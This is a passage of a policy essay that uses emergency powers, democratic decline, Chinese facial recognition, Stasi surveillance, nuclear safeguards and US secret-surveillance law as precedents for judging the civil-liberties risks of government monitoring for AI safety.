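A state of emergency lets a head of government bypass the usual democratic limits to deal with a grave threat. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Like Murphy and O'Reilly, they used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) database. They described an earlier version of the research in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), where they counted 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Their comparison accounted for economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86 per cent of the time.

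*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) analysed a larger dataset, in which democracies began a serious decline in about 2.2 per cent of years. If that rate applied here, an emergency would raise the risk to about 3.8 per cent a year, so most emergencies would pass without lasting damage. In the same dataset, 77 per cent of all completed declines ended in breakdown, with or without an emergency, which makes the 86 per cent less striking.

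Emergencies and democratic decline could also occur together for other reasons. A coup attempt can damage a democracy by itself, and a leader who wants to escape constraints has a motive to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) allowed for this in *When Democracy has a Fever*, the first edition of their paper, by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. That edition put the increase at 59 per cent, for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how they set up the analysis.

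Natural disasters help show whether emergency powers themselves cause democratic decline, because politicians don't cause the disasters. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that emergencies declared over natural disasters were not linked to democratic decline, whereas those declared over man-made crises were. If the extra powers were enough to cause decline, emergencies declared over floods and earthquakes should lead to it too. The political crisis, or what the leader wants from it, seems to matter more. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and the opposition could oversee the government, and that the wording of the emergency provisions mattered.

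Emergency powers can still do great harm when a leader abuses them. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared a state of emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government used these powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this increased the state's capacity while reducing society's.

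An AI agency would normally work under an ordinary statute, with courts and parliament still in place, so these results do not apply to it directly. They would apply if a government took control of AI models by decree after an attack. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, suggests that terrorism could lead to democratic decline through emergency powers, a repressive state apparatus or a populist style of politics, and it tentatively favours the last two explanations. A monitoring agency that a frightened legislature created in a hurry could become part of a repressive apparatus without anyone declaring an emergency.

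India is an example of how little a formal declaration of emergency may matter. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government used so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree, and it passed counterterrorism laws that severely restrict civil liberties. A count of declared emergencies would miss much of this. During the pandemic, researchers at the V-Dem Institute used a broader test, treating any expansion of executive power without a sunset clause and oversight as a violation of democratic standards. That test would also suit an AI statute, though it is a standard the researchers chose, not a finding about what protects democracies.

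### Courts and parliaments

Boese and colleagues divide the survival of democracy into two stages. A democracy can avoid a serious decline or, if that fails, stop the decline before democracy breaks down. In their study, a decline starts when a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total loss reaches at least 0.10. They found 96 such declines in 64 countries between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 stopped short of breakdown.

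New declines in democracy have been more than five times as frequent since 1993 as before, mainly because there are more democracies. The yearly risk for each democracy rose less, from 1.7 to 2.7 per cent, but that is still a serious increase.

Boese and colleagues then tested which conditions were associated with survival at each stage. One was judicial constraints, measured by a V-Dem index that covers how independent judges are and whether the government obeys court rulings and the constitution. Countries with higher scores were less likely to start declining and, if they did, less likely to break down.

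The first effect is small, because even democracies with mediocre courts avoid decline in most years. The second is large. Democracies in decline broke down in about 14 per cent of years. Starting from that average, the estimate implies that a country scoring 0.3 higher on the judicial index, which also runs from 0 to 1, would break down in only about 5 per cent of years. The estimate rests on only 352 country-years, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent.

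V-Dem's index of legislative constraints, which rates oversight by parliament and government agencies, did not predict survival at either stage. Boese and colleagues conclude that courts may be the "last bulwark" against breakdown and that a legislature can do little once a decline has started. But in another part of the same analysis, democracies with strong legislative constraints were significantly less likely to be in decline in any given year, which weakens the case against legislatures. The link could mean that parliaments help to prevent or shorten declines, or only that leaders weaken parliaments during them.

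A similar doubt applies to the courts. A leader who intends to dismantle a democracy may attack the judges first, in which case weak courts are an early sign of decline and not its cause. Boese and colleagues, who make no firm causal claim, used each country's scores from the year before, but that does not remove the doubt if the leader's plan takes several years. Even if weak courts are only a warning sign, a legislature can check for them before creating a monitoring power. Courts also help only in disputes that reach them, which is a particular problem when the monitoring is secret.

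Long experience of democracy predicted survival at both stages. National wealth was associated with a lower risk of starting to decline but made no detectable difference once decline had begun. Having democratic neighbours may help a declining country avoid breakdown, though the evidence for this is weaker. Governments cannot change any of these things quickly, but they can decide how much power to give the courts over a new agency.

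### Decline in established democracies

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. It classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies. Ten countries are new to the list of decliners, including Italy and the United Kingdom. Thirty of the 44 governments repress civil society, and 32 censor the media.

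How alarming this is depends partly on the method of averaging. Weighted by population, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1978. If every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level and only 10 per cent below its 2012 peak. *Democratic resilience in Europe and its limits* notes that most European countries have resisted the trend. All V-Dem scores also depend on the judgement of experts, whose ratings for the most recent year may reflect the mood at the time.

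The American figures are the most worrying for AI policy, because many of the leading developers are American and an American agency would hold much of the power over them. For the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues do not class the United States as a liberal democracy. Its score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while its election scores remained stable. The country had a strong state and a highly organised public, so the durability that Hanioğlu and Yücel found in such countries up to 2015 is not guaranteed to continue.

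A monitoring agency usually outlives the government that creates it. At the average yearly risk since 1993, and assuming each year's risk is independent, a democracy has about a 40 per cent chance of starting a serious decline within twenty years. Old, rich democracies with good courts face a lower risk, but legislators who create a permanent agency still have to consider how it would behave under future governments, and they have reason to put safeguards in place at the start. Carolina Plescia, a political scientist quoted in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, names early action as the most important factor in reversing a decline, along with strong institutions and non-violent protest.

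Leaders who remove constraints often promise a more effective state in return. *Good data on good government* (Dolan 2024) tested that promise on 153 countries, using separate indexes of state capacity and liberal democracy, which avoids some of the overlap in Murphy and O'Reilly's measure. Capacity and liberal democracy generally rose together. On Dolan's own capacity index, which combines administration, public order and creditworthiness, China came 46th, behind Botswana, Malaysia and Bulgaria. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar were exceptions, combining high capacity with little liberal democracy. A comparison at one point in time cannot show whether liberal institutions make states capable, and a state with mediocre capacity overall may still be very good at watching its people.

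### Facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition to control unrest and whether it works. From a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020, they took 9,267 local events of unrest, counting political demands and threats as well as protests. Among almost three million government contracts, they found about 28,000 in which police and other security bodies had bought from firms that make facial recognition. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

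After unrest rose in a prefecture, a district below the province, its security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the following quarter. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

The evidence that unrest causes purchases is strong. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have produced both, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to rule this out. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, but it gives the police no obvious direct reason to buy software. They combined 18 weather measurements with information on whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted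 local unrest. Unrest predicted in this way still led to more purchases, and the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather might also have reduced tax revenue and therefore police budgets, but the result held when they controlled for local revenue.

Showing that the technology reduces unrest is harder, because agencies buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared the effects of similar weather across places, and found that it produced less unrest in those that already owned more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in combined holdings of facial recognition and cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

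Unlike the weather, the earlier purchases in this comparison are not random, so prefectures with a lot of facial recognition might also have had more effective officials or harsher policing. Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and past unrest did not explain the pattern either. These checks make their explanation more likely than the alternatives, but the main estimate is only borderline significant by conventional standards in the simplest version of the analysis. News reports are also an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors its press, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats.

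Buying facial recognition also led police departments to hire fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence for Bullock and colleagues' concern that AI will let rulers rely on fewer people, and so on fewer who might refuse an order.

The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half that included commercial products. Such firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body, a big difference given how few firms export. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police contracts gave the firms money and data that they could reuse. The result is a loop in which spending on repression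 improves the technology, which then makes repression easier. They caution that AI is not the main basis of China's stability and that its AI industry does not depend mainly on repression.

The Chinese Communist Party ruled despotically, unchecked by courts or elections, before it had facial recognition. But the technology seems to have made protest harder, and protest is one of the few checks that remain. A democracy does not become a despotism by buying the same system, but if a government that wants to suppress protest later comes to power, the system will probably help it do so.

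### Buyers abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which a buyer in one country acquired surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, from another. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. They divided the buyers into mature democracies and a group combining weak democracies with autocracies. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

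| Source of the technology | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many surveillance AI systems as weak democracies and autocracies did. Because mature democracies are richer and buy more advanced technology in general, Beraja and colleagues compared these purchases with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. By that measure, weak democracies and autocracies were disproportionately likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China. They were also more likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest, and unrest did not increase their imports of other advanced technology.

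Their purchases also coincided with a wider erosion of democratic institutions. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as part of a concerted effort by governments to consolidate control, so the technology was probably one tool among several and not the origin of the decline. They found no erosion of elections in mature democracies that imported the same Chinese systems. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) makes a compatible theoretical argument that small institutional differences can have larger effects in periods of disruption.

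This is the best evidence that a democracy can own surveillance technology without becoming despotic, but the deals end in 2021, which leaves little time for slow effects to appear. Elections may also fail to show the damage. In the American ratings for 2025, the score for elections held steady while the score for legislative constraints collapsed, so a country could lose important checks on the people who run its surveillance without any sign in its electoral record.

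### The people under surveillance

Even if surveillance does not make a government despotic, it may weaken the public's ability to resist a despotic one. McCloskey argued this but did not measure the effect. The best measurement comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, recruited many informers to report on the people around them.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) uses differences in the number of Stasi informers across East German counties. Because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already discontented or poor, the paper compares counties on either side of internal borders, where living conditions were similar but the density of informers differed. It also uses administrative features of the Stasi to isolate differences that residents had not caused.

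People in parts of East Germany that had had more informers trusted one another and public institutions less after reunification in 1990. They also had lower incomes, were less often self-employed and were more exposed to unemployment. An earlier version of the study, from 2016, also found that people there took less part in social activities and that more of them moved away. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch 2015), the version before that, found fewer patents per head.

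The study compares places within one dictatorship, so it cannot show whether surveillance creates despotism. Its design does give good grounds for thinking that spying harmed the people who lived under it, and that the results do not merely reflect heavier Stasi spying on people who were already unhappy. Some of the later difference may come from migration, if the more trusting or enterprising residents left. Apart from that caveat, the findings support Hayek's fear about the character of a people, since those who distrust their neighbours will find it harder to form the associations that hold a government to account.

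How far this applies to AI depends on who is being watched and by whom. East Germans had reason to distrust the people around them because any friend or colleague could be an informer. A register of chip owners gives people no such reason, though know-your-customer rules come somewhat closer. The damage in East Germany also lasted through the 1990s and 2000s, after the Stasi had gone, so ending a surveillance power with a sunset clause does not restore the trust lost while it was in force.

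## Nuclear material: licences, inspections and the police state that was feared

In the 1970s, critics of nuclear power predicted that democracies would come to watch their ordinary citizens, much as the Stasi watched East Germans for disloyalty, because any of them might steal plutonium. This prediction is the closest precedent for the fear that AI safety will lead to a surveillance state, and enough time has passed to check it.

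### The case against a plutonium economy

Most nuclear reactors run on uranium and turn some of it into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or bombs. Plutonium in used fuel is hard to steal because it is mixed with radioactive waste, and a thief would need massive lead containers to handle it. Once a chemical process called reprocessing has separated the plutonium, a small group can carry it away. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was considering whether to let companies recycle plutonium as ordinary reactor fuel.

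Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, accepted that the nuclear industry's existing safeguards had not seriously threatened civil liberties in two decades. He thought recycling would change that by putting nearly pure plutonium into trucks, fuel factories and reactor stores. The techniques for making a crude bomb were already public and ordinary suppliers sold the other parts, so plutonium was the only thing a bomb-maker lacked.

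Operators look for theft by comparing the amount of plutonium a plant should contain with the amount they measure. Because measurements are imprecise, the AEC tolerated a discrepancy of 0.5 per cent, and a careful employee could steal within that margin. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, the margin is 40 kg a year, enough for several bombs. Accounting does not stop an armed gang either. Ayres concluded that the authorities would also have to vet employees and keep watching them.

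Congress had already authorised the AEC in 1974 to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers. Ayres also described a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made its workers take lie detector tests. The examiners asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had had an affair with a colleague. The company moved workers who refused the test to menial jobs. This is function creep, the use of a monitoring power for purposes other than the one that justified it.

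Thieves from outside the industry would be harder to find. They might be criminals, radicals or foreign agents, and they would hide their intentions, so everyone would be a potential suspect. A study for the AEC had recommended infiltrating groups that might want plutonium. Ayres did not expect judges to block wiretaps, since they had refused none of the 816 applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

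If somebody stole plutonium, the police would have to search for it by hand, because detectors cannot easily find well-wrapped plutonium from a distance. The Supreme Court had already allowed building inspectors to obtain warrants covering whole areas, and Ayres thought the same reasoning would permit searches of entire neighbourhoods. He expected curfews, military detention and perhaps martial law to follow.

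He argued that the country had to weigh the loss of liberty before it licensed recycling, because once plutonium was in circulation and the danger was real, no court would risk a city to protect a right. He wanted the AEC to publish an assessment of the effects on civil liberties and to consider safeguards that burdened people less, such as "spiking" plutonium with highly radioactive material to deter thieves, or putting reactors and fuel plants together in one guarded "nuclear park". According to *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, a law review paper, emergency measures could outlast the emergency, because they would influence later officials and courts might uphold them.

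Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution reached a similar view under Brian Flowers, a physicist who supported nuclear power. Flowers (1976), in *Concerns About the “Plutonium Economy”*, reasoned that security services could not wait for a theft and would have to infiltrate dangerous groups, monitor nuclear workers and the public, and have powers to search and to clear whole areas. He found it remarkable that none of the official documents he had seen expressed any unease about this. He was concerned with the following fifty years, which have now passed.

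The British government replied in May 1977 that it would consider security when planning nuclear systems, partly to minimise any need for measures that threatened civil liberties (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1977). In December an MP proposed a motion demanding that no decision leading to a plutonium economy be made without full regard to those liberties (Hansard, *Nuclear Energy*, 1977). Britain was at least debating the issue in advance, as Ayres had wanted the United States to do.

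The journalist Robert Jungk took the argument further in *Der Atomstaat* (1977), published in English as *The Nuclear State*. According to *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, a sympathetic account from his own library, the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, he thought the main problem was that nobody could undo nuclear fission. Its waste would need strict control for thousands of years, and with enough installations that control would permanently change politics. He expected the industry to examine employees' politics and private lives for any sign of instability. He also predicted that fear of terrorism and nuclear accidents would make governments combine public and private data banks into a single system for watching citizens.

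In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner turned such worries into a general claim about technology. He argued that some technologies are flexible, and their political effects depend on how people design and arrange them, while others require a particular kind of authority, or at least fit it much better than any alternative. His clearest example was the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command whoever governs the country. Winner also distinguished the authority needed inside a technical system from its effects on the society outside, and warned that democracies must keep the habits of the bomb's managers from spreading into public life.

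Winner thought plutonium fuel might cause such a spillover. He accepted that no technology strictly requires any social arrangement, but expected that once the plants were running, people would dismiss as a dreamer anyone who rejected the security measures. His distinction between inside and outside is a practical way to judge the predictions, since guards and background checks at a plutonium factory are very different from informers in the neighbouring town.

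### Licences, accounts and inspectors

Much of the control that governments imposed was confined to nuclear sites. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a licence to build a reactor or hold plutonium. According to Diamond (1981), then a reporter at Newsday, American law required nuclear sites to have physical barriers, surveillance and alarm systems, and allowed deadly force when necessary. Since 1991, people with unescorted access to American nuclear power plants have also had to pass a background investigation and a psychological assessment, and supervisors have had to watch their behaviour afterwards, so Ayres was largely right about the workers.

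The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors governments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has and reports changes. Inspectors then visit to count and measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

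The IAEA sets its goals in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material from which it cannot rule out a state making a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The plutonium figure is higher than the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, about 6 kg, because it allows for losses during manufacture. Inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within three months if it is still in used fuel.

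This system collects a lot of information about factories and almost none about private citizens. The IAEA has no police. A state can reject individual inspectors, and the agency reports violations to a board of governments, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. The inspected states therefore keep the inspectors firmly in check, but this also makes it hard to stop a state that cheats.

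### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. The agency had been checking Iraq's declarations, which omitted the programme.

In response, the IAEA approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces and test for traces of nuclear material. This monitoring is substantially broader but still concerns industrial sites and research, which suggests that an inspectorate can correct a serious blind spot without watching the public.

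In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, expelled them in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Flowers had already noted that inspectors depend on the consent of governments and that a member could leave the treaty with three months' notice.

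Iran shows that the weakness remains. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The stock contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

All three failures came from too little power over states, and closer surveillance of ordinary people would not have prevented any of them. An international AI agency could fail in the same way if it detected a forbidden training run and nobody was willing to stop it.

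### The Traube affair

West Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Verfassungsschutz, committed the worst documented abuse of an individual. Its victim, Klaus Traube, ran Interatom's development of fast-breeder reactors, which use plutonium as fuel. The agency regularly listened to the telephone of Inge Hornischer, a lawyer who had handled Traube's divorce and had radical clients. According to Time, which reported the affair in early 1977, agents found that the "Klaus" who often talked to her was one of Interatom's leading nuclear experts. They then learned that he had been on holiday with Hans-Joachim Klein, who four months later took part in the kidnapping of OPEC ministers in Vienna.

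Nine days after that attack, one agent questioned Traube on a skiing trip while others, helped by an expert lock-picker from the foreign intelligence service, broke into his house near Cologne, photographed his letters and hid a microphone. They found nothing incriminating and broke in again two months later to remove the microphone. The agency had warned Interatom about his friends, and the company dismissed him in February 1976. Traube demanded an investigation and received a letter clearing him, but he did not get his job back.

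The public learned what had happened only because somebody gave the agency's file to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Members of the Bundestag (1977), West Germany's parliament, asked the government in writing whether anyone had paid for the file.

The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, had approved the bugging, code-named "Operation Müll" (rubbish), according to the German weekly Jungle World. He defended the break-in by citing a constitutional clause on imminent danger and noted that terrorists had tried to invade French nuclear facilities three times in 1975. The suspicion had some basis, because Klein was a terrorist and Traube knew how to handle plutonium. But officials decided in secret that this justified breaking into his home, and Traube lost his career over a suspicion that the government later withdrew.

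Maihofer resigned in June 1978, which *Jungle World* links to the evidence in *Der Spiegel*. Manfred Walter, who compiled a chronicle of the agency's scandals for the German civil-liberties journal CILIP in 1987, maintained that interior ministers had only ever resigned over organisational blunders, never over violations of basic rights. Both accounts have some basis, since Maihofer's critics also blamed him for police mistakes in the search for Hanns Martin Schleyer, an industrialist whom terrorists had kidnapped.

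Parliament also strengthened its oversight of the intelligence services. According to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2022), a chapter on its oversight committees, a new commission replaced an informal arrangement dating from 1956, and the law requires the government to keep the committee fully informed about the services. The motion that set up the commission, the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollkommission* (1978), named eight members from government and opposition parties, including the opposition leader Helmut Kohl. The law came about a year after the Traube story, though that does not prove that the affair caused it. Walter found that over the next nine years the press, not the parliamentary overseers, exposed every scandal that came to light. Overseers who depend on an agency for information may never hear about its abuses.

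Anti-nuclear protesters also faced heavy policing. A police grenade killed a demonstrator at the French breeder reactor at Creys-Malville in July 1977. Ten years later, CILIP reported a proposal for "demonstration-free" areas that could have banned protests around Wackersdorf, where West Germany was building a reprocessing plant. Such policing makes it harder for the public to organise, which is the most dangerous kind of damage in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

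### Why the police state did not arrive

Even so, the general prediction was largely wrong. No democracy has searched a city house by house for plutonium or declared martial law over a nuclear theft. Covert surveillance is harder to rule out, since Traube's microphone became known only through a leak, but nothing on record approaches the constant surveillance of the public that Jungk feared.

One reason is that most countries never built a plutonium economy. *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection from the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, quotes an expert finding that the threat of theft would emerge only with recycling or with reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. President Ford halted American plans for commercial reprocessing in 1976, and President Carter deferred them indefinitely in 1977. West Germany abandoned both Wackersdorf and its breeder reactor at Kalkar. Ayres had predicted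 what would follow from a plutonium economy, and these countries never built one. They retreated partly out of concern about weapons and partly because uranium proved plentiful and recycling was expensive.

France is the best test of whether recycling plutonium leads to a police state, because it went ahead with recycling. Its plant at La Hague has separated about ten tonnes of plutonium in a typical year, and guarded trucks carry the material to a fuel factory in the south. French people have continued to vote, protest and sue their government. The most notorious French abuse concerned nuclear weapons. In 1985, intelligence agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* to stop a protest against bomb tests, killing a photographer. France's experience suggests that a democracy can recycle plutonium without general surveillance, though one country is not enough to establish how risky it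 would be for others.

The small number of sites helps to explain the French result. Governments could protect a few plants with fences, guards and staff checks, so they had less need to look for thieves among the public. The largest AI training runs are also concentrated at a few sites, but guarding data centres does nothing about a model that has already been copied to thousands of private computers.

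Control was also easier because bomb material is hard to make and any theft leaves a shortfall in somebody's accounts. Ayres was right that police would struggle to find a well-hidden package, but smugglers still had to obtain the material and find a buyer. In 1994 police seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in Prague and about 360 grams of plutonium at Munich airport without searching either city. Both amounts were far below a significant quantity, so these cases do not show how a government would react if enough material for a bomb went missing.

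Advanced chips are somewhat scarce, as plutonium is, so proposals for AI monitoring often begin by counting them. Model weights are harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inventory would not show the loss, and the police could never be sure they had recovered every copy. A citywide search would therefore make less sense for stolen weights than for stolen plutonium. The government would have more reason to monitor what people did with their computers, with no natural point at which to stop.

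The law is a weaker explanation than it first appears. West Germany's constitution declares the home inviolable, yet agents entered Traube's twice. Legal rights did not prevent the break-ins, though they mattered afterwards because they gave the press and parliament a standard for condemning them. AI agencies in democracies will operate under similar laws and could fail in similar ways.

Ayres's argument about timing applies to AI more directly than his forecast does. A model on its developer's servers is somewhat like plutonium in used fuel, and publishing a dangerous model's weights is like separating the plutonium and giving it away. Someone who fears a surveillance state therefore has a reason to support narrow controls on developers before release. But governments gave up plutonium fuel when it was uneconomic anyway. Open-weight models are useful and cheap, so restricting them would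 mean giving up far more, and the case for doing so depends on how dangerous a particular model is.

### An inspector who learns only yes or no

Nuclear research has also produced a way to inspect something without learning its secrets. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some warheads and must show inspectors that the warheads it presents are real. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but they could also reveal the weapon's design, which might teach the inspectors how to build a better bomb.

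An information barrier puts a radiation detector and a simple computer inside a sealed box. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the computer can check whether it is present, whether its mixture of isotopes is typical of weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The box then shows a green light for yes or a red light for no, and nobody sees the measurements. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

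The host country worries that the box secretly records data, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a green light. Designers therefore use simple parts that both sides can examine. The host can also supply several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

A lump of weapons plutonium that is not a warhead can pass a test that checks only a few properties. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing each object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through the object and leave marks in an array of detectors. The host secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough marks that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

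Suppose, ignoring random variation, that a genuine warhead adds 300 marks to one detector and 700 to another. The host preloads the first with 700 marks and the second with 300, and both end at 1,000. The inspectors see the same total on every detector, so they learn nothing about the design. A fake that added 400 marks to the first detector would bring it to 1,100.

The host could try to cheat by preparing detectors that suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the accepted warhead and which to use on the object under test. A host who prepares one set for each has a 1 in 2 chance that the inspectors will pair them as intended, and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection over five independent rounds. Researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads.

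This comes close to Bostrom's "structured transparency", in which officials see only what they legitimately need. Some proposals to inspect data centres borrow the idea. But the method works only if the two sides agree in advance on a precise question and the host brings the object to be tested. An information barrier at Tuwaitha could have confirmed everything Iraq declared and still not revealed the enrichment programme it hid.

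## Secret surveillance under law: the United States, Germany and Britain

Nuclear inspectors work in the open, and the companies and governments they inspect can complain if they go too far. Because intelligence agencies work in secret, Klaus Traube did not know about the microphone in his house and could not object to it. Democracies try to protect people in his position by letting judges, inspectors and members of parliament see what the public cannot. The United States has the longest public record of how well this works, and Germany and Britain rebuilt their systems in different ways after the same leak in 2013.

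### The Church Committee and the secret court

In March 1971 burglars took the files of an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted copies to newspapers. One document led reporters to COINTELPRO, a programme in which the FBI had secretly tried to disrupt political groups since 1956. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate then set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate.

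The Church Committee reported in 1976 that the agencies had spied on lawful political activity under presidents of both parties. The CIA had opened almost a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. For thirty years telegraph companies had given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The NSA also had a watch list of about 1,650 American names that came to include opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and in 1964 sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. Most of these programmes began by targeting foreign spies or violent groups and spread to critics of the government, which is function creep on a large scale.

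Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap somebody inside the country for intelligence purposes, the government must now show a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The chief justice selects the court's eleven federal judges, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). They sit in secret and normally hear only from the government.

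After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush went around this court. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the federal privacy oversight board, recounts that he secretly authorised electronic surveillance to prevent terrorism. *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. The exposure led Congress to legalise much of what Bush had done, temporarily in 2007 and then in 2008 through Section 702 of FISA. The new law gave the agencies far more power than the 1978 act had.

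### Snowden and the phone records

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. In the first one they published, the secret court ordered the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The NSA had gathered such records in bulk since 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. From 2006 the court approved the collection under a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everybody's records were relevant because any of them might later prove useful. No opposing lawyer argued against this, and the court did not write a full opinion explaining its approval until August 2013, after the leak.

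The internal checks did catch violations. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that it had broken the programme's rules. The NSA had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton restricted the programme for months. But the officials and judges who enforced the rules had already accepted that the programme itself was lawful.

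Secrecy kept outsiders from challenging the surveillance. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against Section 702 by Amnesty International and others because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Senator Ron Wyden knew from his seat on the intelligence committee that the NSA was collecting phone records, but secrecy rules stopped him from telling the public. At an open hearing that March, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no.

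The Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the proof that Amnesty had lacked, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. The privacy board had reported in 2014 that it could find no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference.

The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 left phone records with the companies and let the NSA request only those connected to a particular suspect. It also told the court to consider appointing an outside lawyer in important cases, and required the government to publish significant rulings and yearly statistics. Even the narrower programme failed. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because the companies had sent some that it had no right to hold, and the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2020.

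### From a foreign target to an American's email

Section 702 covers foreigners abroad who use American communications companies. It would apply, for example, if an NSA analyst wanted to read the email of a foreign arms broker in Istanbul who had an account with an American provider.

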